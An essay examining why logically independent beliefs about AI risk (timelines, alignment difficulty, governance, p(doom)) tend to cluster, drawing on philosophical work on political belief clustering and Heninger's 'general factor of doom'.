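# Suspicious Correlation Among Logically Independent Beliefs About AI Risk

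## AI-risk beliefs and what it means for them to be independent

People who expect very capable artificial intelligence soon often also expect that it will be hard to control, that governments will respond badly and that the outcome will be a catastrophe. Many opponents of that view reject all four claims. Political opinion has a similar pattern. In the United States, for example, a person's view on gun control predicts their view on abortion fairly well. Some philosophers take the political pattern as a sign that something other than evidence is shaping people's beliefs, and one could suspect the same of beliefs about AI. Whether that suspicion is justified depends on which of these beliefs are relevant to one another.

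Suppose two people, Nora and Victor, hold opposite views about AI. Nora thinks that AI will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work by 2030 and far surpass them within months. She thinks nobody will know how to make such systems pursue the goals their developers intend. She expects terrorists to use AI for mass killing, a small group to use it to seize a state, and governments to do too little about any of this. She puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 50%. Victor disagrees with her on each of these points.

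An observer who hears Nora's date for human-level AI can guess her other six answers. This seems odd because the questions call on different knowledge, such as trends in computing for one and the habits of legislatures for another. A person could also expect human-level AI by 2030, think it fairly easy to control, and fear mainly the people who will control it. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers. If people settled each question separately and split evenly on each, only about one person in 64 would hold either Nora's full set or Victor's. If far more do, some of their answers may come from temperament or the people around them. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, and his own concern to being "mildly depressed". A more charitable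 explanation is that Nora's answers all follow from a single view of what AI is.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two groupings of belief. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

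Philosophers call such a grouping a cluster. Hedden explains in *The Rational Partisan* that a cluster only needs to be more common than other particular combinations of answers. Suppose 5% of people share all of Nora's views, 5% share all of Victor's, and the other 90% are spread evenly over the remaining 126 combinations. Each mixed combination is then held by about 0.7% of people, so Nora's and Victor's views form two clear clusters even though 90% of people belong to neither.

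### The questions people disagree about

A person's *timelines* are their beliefs about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and the predicted dates vary with them. Field defined it for his respondents as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, which is a stricter definition than Nora's. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

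*Alignment* is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. In *misuse*, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, and in *power concentration*, a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a state or the world. Both dangers are separate from misalignment, since they can happen with a system that does exactly what its users want.

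The question of what governments can do can be divided further. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, listed nine questions relevant to AI catastrophe, including two about governance: how hard it is to design good rules for AI research, and how hard it is to put them in place and enforce them. A person could think the first easy and the second hopeless. Heninger also split alignment into several parts, including how hard it is to teach an AI a set of values and how hard it is to build one that accepts correction. The number of questions therefore depends on how finely someone divides them, and if one worry is split into four questions, the answers will naturally be similar.

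*P(doom)* is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figures people quote are hard to compare because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, many experts give no date, and "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field gives no date for either figure. Unlike the other items, P(doom) should be calculated from the rest, so some correlation between it and them follows from arithmetic.

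### Forecasts and policy preferences

Most of these questions are about what will happen, but whether to pause AI development and how fast to build AGI are questions about what people should do. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in surveys. Field reports "desired AGI timelines", but he got them by asking when we *should* build AGI, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. Nora might answer "never" and still expect AGI by 2030, which would explain much of her alarm.

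In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and labelled each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree on questions including how fast it will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only what guests said on one podcast, and their private reasons may differ. Still, it suggests that Nora and Victor disagree mostly about matters of fact.

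This makes independence easier to define for AI-risk beliefs than for political ones. Evidence and probability apply to claims that will turn out true or false, but they apply less well to preferences, which rest on values as well as forecasts. Someone who forecasts disaster and wants a pause has also judged that avoiding the disaster justifies a pause. From here on, "independence" means a relation between forecasts unless the text says otherwise.

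### Three definitions of independence

The philosopher Michael Huemer calls two beliefs "logically unrelated" if neither, if true, would be evidence for or against the other. His example of an unrelated but correlated pair is support for gun control and support for welfare programmes. The definition is from a passage that circulated online as *The clustering of political beliefs* (2008) and reappeared in a 2016 essay.

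Four years after that essay, Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* used a different test, calling two issues "orthogonal" if a position on one doesn't commit you to any particular position on the other. Someone who thinks that helping the worst off matters most could still favour or oppose a higher minimum wage, because economists dispute whether minimum wages help the poorest. By Joshi's test, the minimum wage and affirmative action are therefore orthogonal even for people who share that principle.

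Hedden thinks both definitions are on the right track but fail. Joshi's relies on commitment, which is too strong a notion. Someone who favours publicly funded health care isn't committed to publicly funded schools, but one view clearly gives some support to the other, which Joshi's test would miss. This matters a lot for AI, where few answers to one question strictly commit anyone to an answer to another. Nora could consistently believe in AGI by 2030 and a p(doom) of 1%. Under Joshi's test, nearly every pair of AI questions would count as orthogonal, even when one answer is a fair reason to lean towards the other.

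A subtler defect in Huemer's definition is that it would stop applying in the cases he wanted to discuss, where people can see the clusters. Suppose you know that people's answers to two unrelated questions fall into two packages, and you have some reason to think one package is right on both. Then learning that its answer to the first question is true should raise your confidence in its answer to the second. The pattern of opinion has made one belief evidence for the other, so by Huemer's wording the two are no longer unrelated.

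Hedden's repair is to leave evidence of that sort out. Two beliefs are independent if they are probabilistically independent given only the direct, or first-order, evidence. Call that evidence E. Then A and B are independent when

P(A | B and E) = P(A | E),

which means that adding B to the direct evidence leaves the probability of A where it was. For the difficulty of alignment, E would include experiments on trained systems and arguments about how training works. It would exclude the fact that Hinton is worried, or that worried people also tend to have short timelines. Those facts are higher-order evidence: evidence about who believes what, and how they came to believe it.

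This is the best of the three definitions, and the one to keep in mind below. But as Hedden himself points out, it needs a sharp line between the two sorts of evidence, and he has argued elsewhere, with Kevin Dorst, that no such line exists. The definition is also hard to apply to AI in practice, because few people have run alignment experiments, and for most of the rest, expert opinion is the bulk of their evidence.

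### A link within one person's beliefs and a correlation across people

All three definitions concern what one body of evidence supports, or what one reasoner may conclude. A survey measures whether people who give a high answer to one question also give a high answer to another. Beliefs can easily be independent in one of these senses but not the other. In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén keeps the two separate by defining "unrelated" within a single person's probabilities and then asking how opinions on unrelated topics could come to correlate in a population. One way he describes involves trust. If you think somebody is wrong about one thing, you have some reason to discount what they tell you about the next, so you drift towards the people who already agree with you.

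Two beliefs can be correlated across people even when each person treats them as independent. Let A be "AI systems prove very hard to align" and B be "the major powers never agree on limits to AI". Nora gives each a probability of 0.9 and treats them as independent, so she gives 0.81 to both being true (0.9 × 0.9). Victor also treats them as independent but gives each 0.1, so he gives 0.01 to both. Learning that B was true would not change either person's probability for A. But in a survey of a hundred people, half like Nora and half like Victor, everyone with a high answer on A would also have a high answer on B, and the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, would be exactly 1.

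The correlation may come from mood, or from a third belief, C, for instance that advanced AI will be so unlike earlier technology that neither existing engineering methods nor existing diplomacy will work on it. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.9 if C is true and 0.1 if C is false, and are independent once C is settled. If Nora is sure C is true and Victor is sure it is false, they will give exactly the answers above. A third person, who gives C a probability of 0.5, will give A and B 0.5 each and give 0.41 to both being true (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01). Her P(A given B) is 0.41 / 0.5, or 0.82, because B would be good evidence for C and C would make A likely. If the direct evidence leaves C open, as hers does, A and B fail Hedden's test for independence, even though Nora and Victor both treat them as independent. The survey result would be the same whether the cause was C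 or mood.

People's answers about two claims can also be uncorrelated even when everyone thinks the claims are linked. Suppose everyone agrees that B makes A more likely, and everyone gives B a probability of 0.5. One person puts A at 0.9 if B is true and 0.5 if it is false, which averages to 0.7. Another says 0.6 and 0.2, which averages to 0.4. Both think B raises the probability of A by 0.4, but a survey would show no correlation because their answers on B don't vary. Strictly, r is undefined here, but with a little random noise in the answers on B it would be around zero.

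Beliefs can even correlate in the opposite direction from the one their logical relationship suggests. Huemer observed that animal rights and a right to life for the fetus support each other, since both call for a generous view of which beings have rights, but people who accept one are less likely to accept the other. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which founded much of this research, gives a budgetary example in which the Americans who favoured more government welfare services tended to be the ones who most insisted on lower taxes.

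Converse used "static constraint" for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others, and "dynamic constraint" for the chance that changing one belief would force the person to change others. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) tested dynamic constraint by randomly assigning people to read one of four opinion pieces or none. Each piece took a libertarian position on a single subject, such as the flat tax or veterans' health care. In one sample, of 2,181 congressional staffers, journalists and other professionals, opinions on different subjects had an average correlation of 0.22. The pieces moved this group's opinions by 0.22 standard deviations on the subject they covered and by 0.01 on the other subjects. Across all three samples, the effect on other subjects was −1.7% of the effect on the piece's own subject, with a 95% interval from −8% to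 6%, according to the *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)*.

For the professionals alone, who are probably the closest match to AI experts, the interval is much wider, about ±26%, so a modest spillover among them remains possible. The experiment also measured whether people adjust their other opinions, not whether they should. But studies with other designs have had similar results. The sociologist Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, describes dynamic constraint as "regularly tested, and rarely found", and adds that most researchers who look for it don't publish their trials.

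Still, the psychologist Mark Brandt, a guest of Grossmann in *How we connect our political beliefs*, finds that individuals do have coherent belief systems, though these may not match the divisions in society at large. A one-off survey can't reveal these systems. Brandt and Morgan (2022) argue in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems* that such data mix variation within people with variation between them, and that the two can't be separated using the data alone.

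Heninger proposed surveying AI safety researchers on many questions to see how closely their answers correlate. The survey would show whether Nora and Victor are typical. To learn whether Nora sees a link between timelines and catastrophe, someone would have to ask her how likely extinction by 2100 is if AGI arrives in 2030, and compare that with her answer for 2060.

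## The argument that clustered beliefs are a warning sign

Political disagreements are widespread, strong and persistent. In *Why people are irrational about politics*, Huemer thinks the best explanation is that most people are irrational about politics, rather than that the questions are unusually hard or the evidence too thin. Part of his case is that political beliefs cluster. He argues in *The clustering of political beliefs* that if people worked out each opinion from the evidence, their answers to unrelated questions would not correlate.

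Huemer allows one innocent explanation for clustered beliefs. Some people may be good at finding the truth in general, because they are intelligent or well informed, and they would tend to be right about both affirmative action and abortion. That would produce a cluster of true beliefs, but not a second cluster with the opposite answer to everything, because people who are bad at finding the truth should miss it more or less at random. Their beliefs, he writes, "should not be systematically directed away from the truth". Since America has two opposed clusters, he concludes that probably neither is the true one.

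Joshi developed this into a longer argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Large numbers of Americans hold one of two opposed sets of answers to a long list of political questions.
2. Many of the questions are orthogonal, so agreement on one does not account for agreement on the next.
3. If one side is right on nearly all the disputed questions, the other side is wrong on nearly all of them.
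4. It is hard to find a believable psychological explanation of how a large group could be so consistently wrong about unrelated subjects.
5. It is more likely that neither side has a monopoly on the truth, and that both hold their views for reasons that don't track it.

Someone who confidently holds all of one side's views should therefore become less sure of them, or at least look harder at the other side's evidence.

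Joshi's diagnosis is milder than Huemer's. He thinks the cause may be an irrational influence, but may also be skewed evidence to which each person responds sensibly. In *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, Joshi compares this to drawing ten marbles from the top of an urn and getting eight blue and two red. You would reasonably conclude that most of the marbles are blue. But if you learned that somebody had weighted the red ones with iron and shaken the urn, you would lose much of your reason to think so, since the red ones would tend to sink whatever the proportions. Social pressure can skew evidence similarly. People keep quiet about facts that embarrass their side, so the facts that circulate within it tend to be favourable.

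*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) offers a more generous account. It holds that trusting your own side more can be a sincere attempt to get things right, since people who share your values seem less likely to deceive you and more likely to judge moral questions well. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but it gives less support to the beliefs themselves, because people on the other side can reason the same way and reach the opposite opinions.

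### How strongly political opinions cluster

Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the public, using similar questions for both. The average association between opinions on domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, it was 0.25 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public. (His coefficient is not r, but zero again means no association.) The politicians' opinions were much more tightly clustered, and he expected the same of newspaper editors and political writers.

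Converse attributed these packages of beliefs mainly to social causes. A very small number of people combine ideas into something that looks like a logical whole, and everyone else receives it ready-made, learning which beliefs go together but often not why. Someone who has learned one package can then misjudge another. For example, the Shakers, a celibate religious community who dressed plainly and held property in common, prized labour-saving devices and invented a forerunner of the washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish would have expected them to dislike technology.

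For more recent opinion, Joshi relies on data that Simon Cullen reported in 2018. Cullen had 406 paid online participants rate their agreement with nine claims on a five-point scale. The claims were about abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. He left the question about political identity until near the end, so that it wouldn't prompt people to answer as members of a side. These are some of the correlations:

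| Pair of claims | r |
|---|---|
| Abortion is usually wrong; same-sex couples should be allowed to marry | −0.544 |
| The minimum wage should rise; police unfairly target African Americans | 0.441 |
| Illegal immigration is a serious problem; gun controls should increase | −0.385 |
| Carbon taxes are a good idea; same-sex couples should be allowed to marry | 0.381 |

The correlation between political identity and each of the nine answers ranged from 0.478 to 0.576, ignoring signs. For comparison, the heights and weights of male college students correlate at about 0.4.

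Cullen's data also contain one dominant pattern. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation among people. If the nine questions were unrelated, the best combination would capture little more than a ninth of the variation, or 11%. Here it captured 44.2%, and the analysis found no other component. This is roughly what we would expect if every pair of answers correlated at 0.37.

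These correlations are strong for a survey, but many people could still hold mixed opinions. If the answers on immigration and guns had been a plain yes or no, with people evenly split on each, a correlation of this size would let you guess one from the other correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Joshi's argument applies fully only to people who hold nearly all of one side's views, and these correlations don't show how many such people there are.

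Some political scientists also find more than one dimension. Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban separate opinions about race and economics from opinions about religious matters such as abortion. Joshi replies that his argument still holds, because immigration, affirmative action and the minimum wage seem logically independent even though all three belong to race and economics. Weeden and Kurzban also find that the two dimensions align much more closely among white Americans in the top fifth for education and similar advantages. Joshi's argument would therefore apply most strongly to an educated and influential group, which fits what Converse found about politicians.

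### The physics exam

Joshi uses an imagined physics exam to show that a cluster of beliefs is no cause for alarm in itself. The general public answers hard multiple-choice questions from separate branches of physics, such as general relativity and solid-state physics. The physicists mostly give the same answers because they mostly give the right ones, while everyone else guesses and their answers scatter. The physicists therefore disagree with nearly everybody, but this gives them no reason to lose confidence.

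Suppose the exam has nine questions with two options each, so there are 512 ways to fill in the answer sheet. A physicist who has a 95% chance of getting each question right has a 63% chance of handing in the perfect sheet. Among 10,000 people who guess, about 20 will hand in each of the 512 possible sheets, including the perfect one and the one with every answer wrong.

Now suppose the examiners find several thousand identical sheets with the wrong answer to every question. Ignorance wouldn't explain this, since an ignorant person gets about half the answers right. Someone could score zero deliberately, but only by knowing physics. The examiners would suspect a common source, perhaps a stolen answer key that somebody had altered.

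Joshi would call the people who handed in those sheets "anti-reliable", meaning that they are wrong more often than if they had guessed. Physicists are reliable, and people who guess are merely unreliable. A liberal who compares her own side to the physicists can't compare conservatives to the people who guess, because conservatives largely agree with one another. If she thinks liberals are right on every disputed yes-or-no question, she has to think conservatives are wrong on every one. A conservative who trusts his own side as much has the same problem.

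Without an advantage, neither camp is likely to be right about everything. Suppose two camps take opposite sides on nine independent yes-or-no questions, and each has an even chance of being right on any one of them. The chance that a given camp is right on all nine is (1/2)⁹, or 1/512, so the chance that either camp is right on all nine is 2/512, or about 0.4%. The chance that either is right on eight or more is about 4%. The most likely result, at 49%, is that one camp gets five right and the other gets four.

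A partisan who says her camp has an advantage would need that advantage to be enormous for the camp to have even a 50% chance of being right on all nine questions. If the camp has a 70% chance of being right on each question, its chance of being right on all nine is only 4%. To raise that to 50%, it would need about a 93% chance on each question, leaving its opponents with 7%.

The pressure on her therefore depends on how much she claims. Joshi says that someone who thinks the other side is only slightly anti-reliable has little to explain, but he doubts that many partisans make so modest a claim. He cites a 2003 study by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended almost entirely on their party's position. The participants denied that their party's position had influenced them, though they thought such positions would influence their opponents.

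The other side can be "anti-reliable" on disputed questions without being drawn towards falsehood. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic intransigence and democratic participation*, gives the example of two people, one of whom is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If they judge 100 yes-or-no questions independently, both will be right on about 54 and both wrong on about 4. They will disagree on the remaining 42, and the better judge will be right on about 36 of those, or 86%. The weaker judge does better than chance overall but is right on only 14% of the disputed questions, because the questions both get right never become disputes. Hedden makes a related objection in arguing that one of two opposed clusters may well have formed around the truth.

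Believing that your opponents are anti-reliable about everything would be much odder, because their agreement would then be evidence against your view. If you are 80% confident that the airport car park needs expanding, and you think your opponents get 30% of such questions right, learning that they agree with you should lower your confidence to 63%. Almost nobody reasons like this, so a sensible partisan claims only that the other side goes wrong on the disputed questions. She still has to explain why millions of people make the same mistakes on largely unrelated subjects.

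### Explanations of how one side could be wrong

Joshi doesn't rule out that a large group could be anti-reliable on unrelated questions, and he discusses a possible example. The economist Bryan Caplan has described how the public systematically disagrees with economists about trade, profits, corporations and employment. Joshi answers that the public's views on these matters vary a good deal, so they form less of a cluster. The errors also have a plausible explanation, which is that human intuitions about economics evolved in small groups. He claims that anyone who thinks a large group is anti-reliable on unrelated questions needs to offer an explanation of that sort. He then considers several that a partisan could give.

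Lower intelligence on the other side, the obvious explanation, wouldn't account for clustered beliefs, because it should make people's answers scatter, as in the exam. The evidence doesn't support it either. Greater cognitive ability goes with more liberal views on social questions and more conservative views on economic ones. Nor does either side seem to reason better about politics. Gampa and colleagues found in 2019 that liberals and conservatives were equally prone to judge an argument valid because they liked its conclusion.

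Distrust of experts would be a better explanation. If experts are reliable on many subjects, a side that habitually rejects what they say could be wrong on many subjects at once. A liberal might point to conservative doubts about universities and climate science. Joshi objects that the distrust is selective. On economic policy, conservatives are often closer to economists than people on the left are, and belief in astrology is more common among liberals. People also have to interpret experts' findings, and both sides misread data that conflict with their politics. In research by Dan Kahan and colleagues, polarisation increased with numerical skill. Some distrust may also be reasonable where most experts in a field share one political outlook.

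Another proposed explanation is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. Some political psychologists report that conservatives have more of it than liberals. This could make the camps differ consistently across many subjects, but it doesn't show which camp is mistaken, because how much attention danger deserves depends on how dangerous the world is. A partisan who wanted to use this explanation would have to work out how dangerous the world is and then show that her own side has roughly the right level of bias. Joshi thinks this might be possible, but hard.

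He finds moral foundations theory the most promising explanation. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgement draws on five basic sensitivities, to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In his surveys, liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives respond to all five about equally. A liberal could argue that loyalty, authority and sanctity mislead people. Conservatives would then be right about the many moral questions that care and fairness settle, on which liberals agree with them, but wrong about the disputed ones. They would also tend to make the same errors, because the same sensitivities would pull them towards the same views on borders, marriage and abortion. This would explain both their errors and their agreement with one another, whereas low intelligence could not explain both.

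Joshi has doubts about the evidence for this theory. Haidt's questionnaire measures sanctity partly by asking whether chastity is an important virtue, and social conservatives will tend to say yes. Liberals may have just as strong a sense of sanctity about the environment or wasted food, which a question about chastity would not detect. A conservative could equally use the theory to argue that liberals are blind to three real sources of moral knowledge. To settle that dispute, someone would have to defend one set of foundations as the better guide to what is right. Joshi leaves this open, and says that whether partisans can escape his argument depends on whether an explanation of this type succeeds.

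The last explanation Joshi considers is manipulation. Powerful interests need broad coalitions, so they might bundle several false positions and persuade their supporters to accept them all. But in a two-party system both sides need coalitions, so a partisan who thinks only her opponents have been manipulated needs some evidence besides the strength of her own arguments. Joshi compares her to a father who believes his two-year-old is the cutest child in the world and, when told that many parents believe the same about their own children, answers "just look at him".

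Much of this part of the argument depends on an empirical finding of symmetry between American liberals and conservatives. Joshi can dismiss intelligence and distrust of experts partly because researchers have compared the two groups and found neither clearly ahead. His conclusion would not automatically apply to a dispute in which one side knew more or had a clear record of better predictions, so anyone using the argument elsewhere has to make the comparison again.

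### How this differs from disagreement between peers

Philosophers have a separate debate about what to do when an epistemic peer disagrees with you. A peer is someone as careful and capable as you who has seen the same evidence. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, under which you should consider yourself and your peer equally likely to be right. Suppose you and a friend judge the results of a long series of races, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident in your own verdict. By the end you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, which Elga considers absurd because all you had learned was that the two of you often disagreed.

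The equal weight view allows partisans to discount the opinions of opponents they don't regard as peers. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these questions too, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough, Beth's disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

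Joshi's argument concerns how opinions are distributed across a whole population. He accepts that disagreement with a single opponent may give a partisan little or no reason to reconsider. The argument doesn't require the two sides to be equally able or to have seen the same evidence, and he thinks they probably haven't.

This is a problem for Ann's reasoning. She discounted Beth's view on abortion because she thought Beth was wrong about souls and rights, which bear on abortion. But suppose Ann also thinks Beth is wrong about gun control, carbon taxes and the minimum wage, and that millions of others have made the same set of errors. Ann can't use those errors to dismiss them all without first explaining why so many people made the same ones.

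Joshi gives a counterexample to the possible objection that only the evidence about each issue matters, not who believes what. In it, you take part in an experiment where you read some statistics on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that most participants they had primed in a certain way came to believe in pet therapy, and most of the others did not, but they won't say which group you were in. You should then become less confident, even if the statistics really do support pet therapy.

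The argument also applies to fewer people than the debate about peers does. It doesn't challenge people who hold a mix of both sides' opinions, however they formed them. Joshi gives the example of Bill, who reads tea leaves and ends up with four conservative and five liberal opinions. Bill is plainly irrational, but the argument doesn't apply to him because his opinions don't cluster.

### Views that follow from a core premise

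A single mistake can easily make someone wrong about many things that depend on it. Joshi imagines an engineer designing a spacecraft to land on the Moon. She thinks that gravitational acceleration there is 2.62 m/s², when it is 1.62. She will overestimate the thrust needed to hover by 62% and expect a fall of 100 metres to take 8.7 seconds, when it would take 11.1. One wrong number explains why all her answers are anti-reliable.

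His political example is Bob, a libertarian who thinks the state may tax people to pay for police, courts and a few public goods, but not for social welfare. If Bob is wrong about that, he will also tend to be wrong about public spending on health care, unemployment insurance and subsidised housing. These questions are not orthogonal, so explaining his errors doesn't require a special theory of his psychology.

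Joshi therefore exempts cases where one principle underlies all the positions on which two camps disagree. In those cases, the clustering raises no problem beyond the usual worries about disagreement and about where people's beliefs come from. He extends the exemption to libertarians, Marxists and anyone else whose views could plausibly follow from a core principle. Such people may still be irrational, for instance if they accepted the principle because they liked the person they heard it from.

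The exemption greatly changes how confident someone can be in a whole set of positions. If Bob is 60% confident in his principle and nine positions strictly follow from it, he can be at least 60% confident that he is right on all nine. Someone who is 60% confident in each of nine independent positions should be only about 1% confident of being right on all of them.

Joshi doesn't think a single principle unifies the beliefs of ordinary liberals or conservatives. Concern for the worst off doesn't determine a position on the minimum wage, and a preference for small government doesn't explain why conservatives want to spend more on border security. Hedden adds that a ban on abortion is a large intrusion by the state. He also cites a 2022 survey by Lewis and Lewis, who considered possible unifying principles and found none adequate.

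Religion is a more plausible explanation for part of the list. A certain reading of Judaism or Christianity could account for conservative views on both abortion and marriage. Joshi allows both secular liberals and religious conservatives to set these two issues aside, because a single mistake about religion would explain why the other side is wrong about both. But if it takes five separate principles to cover all nine issues, the partisan still has to explain why the other side is wrong about all five, which is the original problem applied to principles instead of issues.

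A weaker form of it remains, though. Assuming even odds as before, the chance that one of two opposed camps is entirely right is 0.4% with nine independent questions, 6% with five and 50% with two. With one question it is 100%, since one camp must be right about a single yes-or-no question. Joshi himself says that his argument is weaker when there are fewer principles. Its force against any pair of camps therefore depends heavily on how many separate premises their positions really require.

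People in a camp are not well placed to judge how many of their beliefs are independent. Converse noted that those who know a belief system well tend to feel that each part follows from the rest. Often a few general ideas hold the system together, as survival of the fittest did for social Darwinists. But people who adopt such an idea usually also hear from others what is supposed to follow from it. Converse thought they agree about the implications more than they would if each worked them out alone. So a person can sincerely say that all her views come from one premise when the premise settles only a few of them. A better test would be to find people who accept the premise but have not heard what usually goes with it, and ask them what they think follows.

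## Applied to AI risk: general pessimism or a shared model?

In November 2022, Heninger raised a similar suspicion about AI in an essay for AI Impacts. He guessed that many people who think about AI risk first decide how bad things will be overall, and then answer specific questions to match. He called this overall pessimism a "general factor of doom". Joshi would excuse a cluster of beliefs that follows from one core premise, so the obvious reply to Heninger is that worried people's beliefs cluster because they share a model of AI, not because they are generally pessimistic.

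### The survey of climate experts

Heninger got the idea from a survey about geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate to counter warming. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Climate experts’ views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change*, asked climate negotiators and scientists mainly about methods that reflect sunlight, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The sample was 723 people from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). Of those who gave an answer, 53% wanted more investment in geoengineering research, and 64% would favour large-scale use in a climate emergency.

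Dannenberg recalls in *The future of geoengineering* that the two researchers expected the most worried experts to be the most open to geoengineering, but they found the opposite. In one version of their analysis, experts who expected very bad global consequences from climate change were 9 to 18 percentage points less likely to support more research, other things being equal. Heninger thought this seemed backwards. He guessed that the experts' answers about damage, emissions cuts and geoengineering all mostly expressed how doomed they felt.

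Other results from the survey fit this guess less well. Experts who expected very bad consequences in their home country were 18 to 24 points *more* likely to support research, with expected global damage held constant. Experts from countries where economists project larger losses from warming were also more supportive, and those projections don't depend on the experts' mood. General pessimism could still explain the result for global damage, but the experts evidently also considered what their own countries stood to lose. Pessimism about emissions was not consistently linked to support either. Experts who doubted national climate pledges were less supportive, but expectations about how far countries would cut emissions without a new treaty made little difference.

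A pessimist could also have good reasons to oppose geoengineering. The particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within about a year, so somebody would have to keep replacing them, and stopping abruptly would put great stress on the climate and ecosystems. An expert who doubts that governments will keep their pledges has reason to doubt that they would manage such a programme well for decades. In a more recent survey, *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, 3% of experts supported deploying methods that reflect sunlight, while 44% supported deploying methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The experts' comments tended to favour precaution.

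In the comments on Heninger's essay, a reader called "Ape in the coat" offered another explanation: the experts already had a preferred solution. On this account, someone who wants deep cuts in emissions will treat the expected damage as a reason for them and see geoengineering as a competitor, because the better it works, the less the cuts matter. Another reader, sanxiyn, objected that no single policy would solve the whole problem, so geoengineering should complement whatever the experts favour. "Ape in the coat" answered that experts can favour a package of policies and still see geoengineering as a rival to it.

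The same reader suspected that people who put their hope in technical alignment research are pessimistic about regulating AI for this reason. That would produce correlated answers even if these people were not pessimistic in general. The correlation would be reasonable if they first concluded that regulation will fail, since that gives them more reason to want technical research. It would not be reasonable if they started out wanting technical research, because that is no evidence that regulation will fail.

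### How a general factor of doom would work

Heninger thinks people should answer specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and use those to work out p(doom). Someone with a general factor of doom starts with overall pessimism and works back to the specific questions. Heninger doesn't know where that pessimism comes from, but it might be from thinking hard about one question or from a gloomy outlook on life. His method takes more work, so he wouldn't be surprised if few people used it.

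Suppose a catastrophe requires AGI by 2040, a failure of alignment, and a failure by governments to contain the result. Someone who estimates these probabilities at 60%, 40% and 50%, each conditional on the earlier events, gets a p(doom) of 12%. Someone who starts from a p(doom) of 80% needs all three probabilities to be at least 80% and to average at least about 93%. She may find arguments for three high numbers without noticing that she began with the conclusion.

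Heninger listed nine questions that are relevant to AI catastrophe:

1. How long will it be until someone develops AGI?
2. How abrupt will the takeoff be after that?
3. How fragile are good values, or are two similar ethical systems about equally good?
4. How hard is it to teach an AI a set of values?
5. How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction?
6. Will simple alignment failures happen before catastrophic ones?
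7. How likely is human extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for AI research?
9. How hard is it to put that governance in place and enforce it?

Heninger accepts that some of these answers should correlate, but expects people to disagree about which. One person might sort the questions into those about whether AGI is simple and those about whether aligning things is hard, and expect correlations only within each group. Another might think that AIs will resemble people, so that aligning an AI and aligning a government are about equally hard. A correlation across all nine answers would surprise him.

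He compares this to two known biases. The halo effect occurs when one good feature of a person or brand makes someone think well of its other features, and the "horns effect" is the same with a bad feature. Mood affiliation, a term from the blog Marginal Revolution, means judging an argument by what it does to the mood around a subject. A general factor of doom seems less emotional to him, because people who have one can give detailed arguments for each answer. He finds the futures they describe plausible. His complaint is that they concentrate on a few futures, in which nearly everything goes badly or nearly everything goes well, when so much is in dispute. (Gregory Lewis's "suspicious convergence" is a different error, in which a person's conclusions stay the same after their worldview changes.)

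### His evidence and proposed tests

Heninger admitted that he had only a vague impression, and no good evidence, that people's answers to the nine questions correlate. He looked at three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, and none of the pairs looked correlated. One pair was the chance that humans go extinct because they lose control of human-level AI and the chance that such AI arrives within ten years. The other two paired the arrival of human-level AI with how fast technology, or AI itself, would advance in the two years afterwards.

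He thought the survey was probably irrelevant because its respondents were not AI safety researchers. He also couldn't tell whether they had several detailed models of AI or not even a simple one. But if timelines and extinction risk belong to one sensible model, people who use that model should also give correlated answers to both. A few spot checks can't rule out a modest correlation, but they suggest that most machine-learning researchers had neither a strong general factor of doom nor a strong shared model.

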